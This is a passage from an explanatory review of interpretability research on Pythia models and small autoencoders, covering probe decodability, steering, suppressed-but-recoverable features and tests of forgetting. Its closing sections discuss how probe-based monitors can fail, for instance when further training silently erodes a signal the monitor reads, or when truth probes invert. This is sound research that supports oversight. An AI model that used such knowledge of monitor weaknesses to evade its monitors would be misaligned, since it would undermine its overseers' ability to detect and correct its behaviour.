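*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared decoding and steering during the training of six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a new linear probe for the correct label in four kinds of simple task. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.990, even at step 1,000. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

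To measure use, Xun added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and let the fixed model continue running. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Of the other five, four early combinations showed a significant effect opposite to the expected one, and one showed a significant effect as expected, which was gone by the next measurement. About two significant effects would be expected by chance.

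The representations in this experiment never reliably became causal, despite the subtitle's claim that they become readable before they become causal. The null results also don't rule out that the models used the label. In the two largest models, a random direction typically had an effect of about 0.03, which is the reported noise floor. The largest effect of any probe direction in the study was 0.016, so a real effect of that size would have been hard to detect in those models.

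The push also became smaller relative to the activations. In the largest model, the typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the natural component early in training and about half of it at the end. Xun divides the effect by the size of this component and interprets the low ratio as a sign that the model increasingly ignores the label. But the ratio would fall 57-fold even if the push always had the same effect, because the component grew by that factor. Stronger pushes also had no effect, which makes it less likely that the push was just too weak. Still, the test covers one direction at one layer, and a logistic probe's direction may differ from the one the model uses.

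A decoded direction can also affect the model in the opposite way from what one would expect. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the task of choosing the name that occurs only once. Early in training, Pythia models tend to choose the repeated name instead. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name in only 31.7% of cases. A signal marking the name as repeated may have caused the error. At the second mention of the name, Dahiya and Blondin fitted a direction that separated repeated from non-repeated names, then subtracted it with increasing strength.

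| Strength of subtraction | Right name chosen, % | Preference for the right name, logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7 | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 29.7 | −0.807 |
| 1 | 29.0 | −0.859 |
| 2 | 27.0 | −0.954 |
| 4 | 23.0 | −1.072 |

Random directions, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels, had almost no effect. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the decoded direction did not cause the error, and this follows from their results. The model did worse without the direction, though, so it would be wrong to call it unused. Dahiya and Blondin fitted the direction on the same 300 prompts they used for the test. They did not refit the decoder afterwards, so it is unknown how much information about repetition remained. Subtracting a direction several times over does more than delete it and can insert the opposite signal.

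Using other interventions, Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 attention heads as a cause. These heads copied the repeated name to the output, and replacing their outputs with their averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the model's preference for the right name by 0.804 logits. A head that later suppresses the repeated name was still almost inactive, with 0.9% of its attention on the second mention. A thousand steps later, it put 84.9% of its attention there.

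The role of the activation at the second mention also changed. Replacing it with one from a prompt without the repetition improved the preference by 0.953 logits at step 2,000 but worsened it by 4.123 logits at the end of training. Random vectors of the same size had nearly identical effects, so the effects came from disrupting the original activation rather than from the name that replaced it. A result about use at one point in training may not hold later, because the downstream computation keeps changing.

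### Silent but recoverable

A property can disappear from a model's output but remain in the model's activations. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, examined this in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input had 16 features, each present 10% of the time, and the network compressed them into a representation, h, of four numbers. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, had opposite directions in h. The researchers first trained the network to reconstruct all the features, then added a penalty on its output for B.

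The output for B is

output = max(0, u·h + b),

where u is a weight vector and b a constant, called the bias. If u·h is 0.3 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent, a bias of −0.5 gives an output of 0 in both cases. Raising the bias to −0.1 gives 0.2 and 0, so the output distinguishes them again. The information was in u·h all along, below the threshold.

The trained networks behaved similarly. When the encoder, which computes h, was held fixed, the penalty lowered the output's AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring only the old bias raised it to 0.820. The recovery was still partial, since at a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 37% of the inputs that contained B. The table compares this case with one in which the encoder trained at the same rate as the rest of the network. Its figures are AUROCs averaged over 30 networks, and the probes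 were new.

| During suppression | Output with old bias restored | Linear probe | Decision-tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder fixed | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Encoder trained | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.722 |

In the first row, the probe scores could not have changed, because suppression altered only the computation after h. In the second row, the signal weakened, but the decision trees could still detect it. Their score fell to 0.502 when Samanta and colleagues added a little noise to h, so the remaining signal was fragile.

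The penalty on B's output was not needed to make the signal fade. B was independent of the other features, so its contribution to h could only disturb their reconstruction. If v is B's contribution to h, σ² the variance of B, n the number of outputs, and H a matrix that describes how strongly the other outputs respond to changes in h, the disturbance adds

(σ²/n) · vᵀHv

to the loss under simplifying assumptions. Training can lower this loss by shrinking v. To test the explanation, Samanta and colleagues took the suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, with the encoder free to change. The length of v fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, and a linear probe for B fell to 0.508. When B was absent from all the training inputs, v did not change. When they trained only B's own output, v shrank only to 0.176 and the probe still scored 0.882.

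The study supports its claim that a silent output is poor evidence of forgetting, but how to recover the signal depends on the network. In a deeper version, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.538 because another layer between h and the output had changed. In a version with a smooth output function, the suppressed output was very small but still had an AUROC of 0.851, so nothing needed restoring. Recovery tests also need inputs without the feature. For example, replacing the threshold with an absolute value increased the output for B, but the output for A was even larger, and the AUROC was 0.159.

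### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Whether a developer wants a model to forget something or to hide a job applicant's gender, someone else could try to recover the information by training a new classifier on the activations, so a refitted probe is the relevant test. In the autoencoder with a fixed encoder, the refitted probe still detected B when the output no longer reflected it.

As with erasure, a probe's failure is evidence only about probes of the same kind, so developers should try several kinds. Someone who can retrain the whole model may also recover more information than any probe of a single layer.

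A successful probe needs a baseline too, because it may detect something the model never had to learn. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could recover tense from models whose training made tense useless. When testing whether a model has forgotten something, the natural baseline is a model trained from the start without that material. If a new probe does equally well on both, its success doesn't show that forgetting failed. For a stored fact, such as a person's address, the probe's training labels must not reveal the answer, or the probe may memorise it.

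### What a monitor needs

A monitor only needs to decode a property, so it can read a representation that the model doesn't use. In the counting model, a monitor could read the count from the final object tokens even though copying them no longer affected the answer. Xun similarly distinguishes between probes as sensors and probes as levers, and argues that early, near-perfect decodability supports using them as sensors.

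A probe can detect the correct label without predicting the model's answer. At step 1,000, the largest Pythia model's probe identified the correct label almost perfectly, while the model's answer score was barely better than chance. A developer who used the probe to predict the model's answers would have done little better than guessing. Developers who use a probe to monitor behaviour need to check it against what the model does, including in contexts unlike the training data, where truth probes can invert.

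The frozen probe's score is the one that matters for a deployed monitor, because that probe reads the activations. A refitted probe shows whether retraining the monitor could restore its accuracy after the model has changed. Further training is a particular risk to the monitor when the model doesn't use the property, because it can then weaken the signal without making the model worse at its task. In the experiment by Samanta and colleagues, training the other 15 outputs lowered the score of a linear probe for B from 0.867 to 0.508. The error on those outputs fell by a third, so a developer could not have detected the loss from the network's performance alone.
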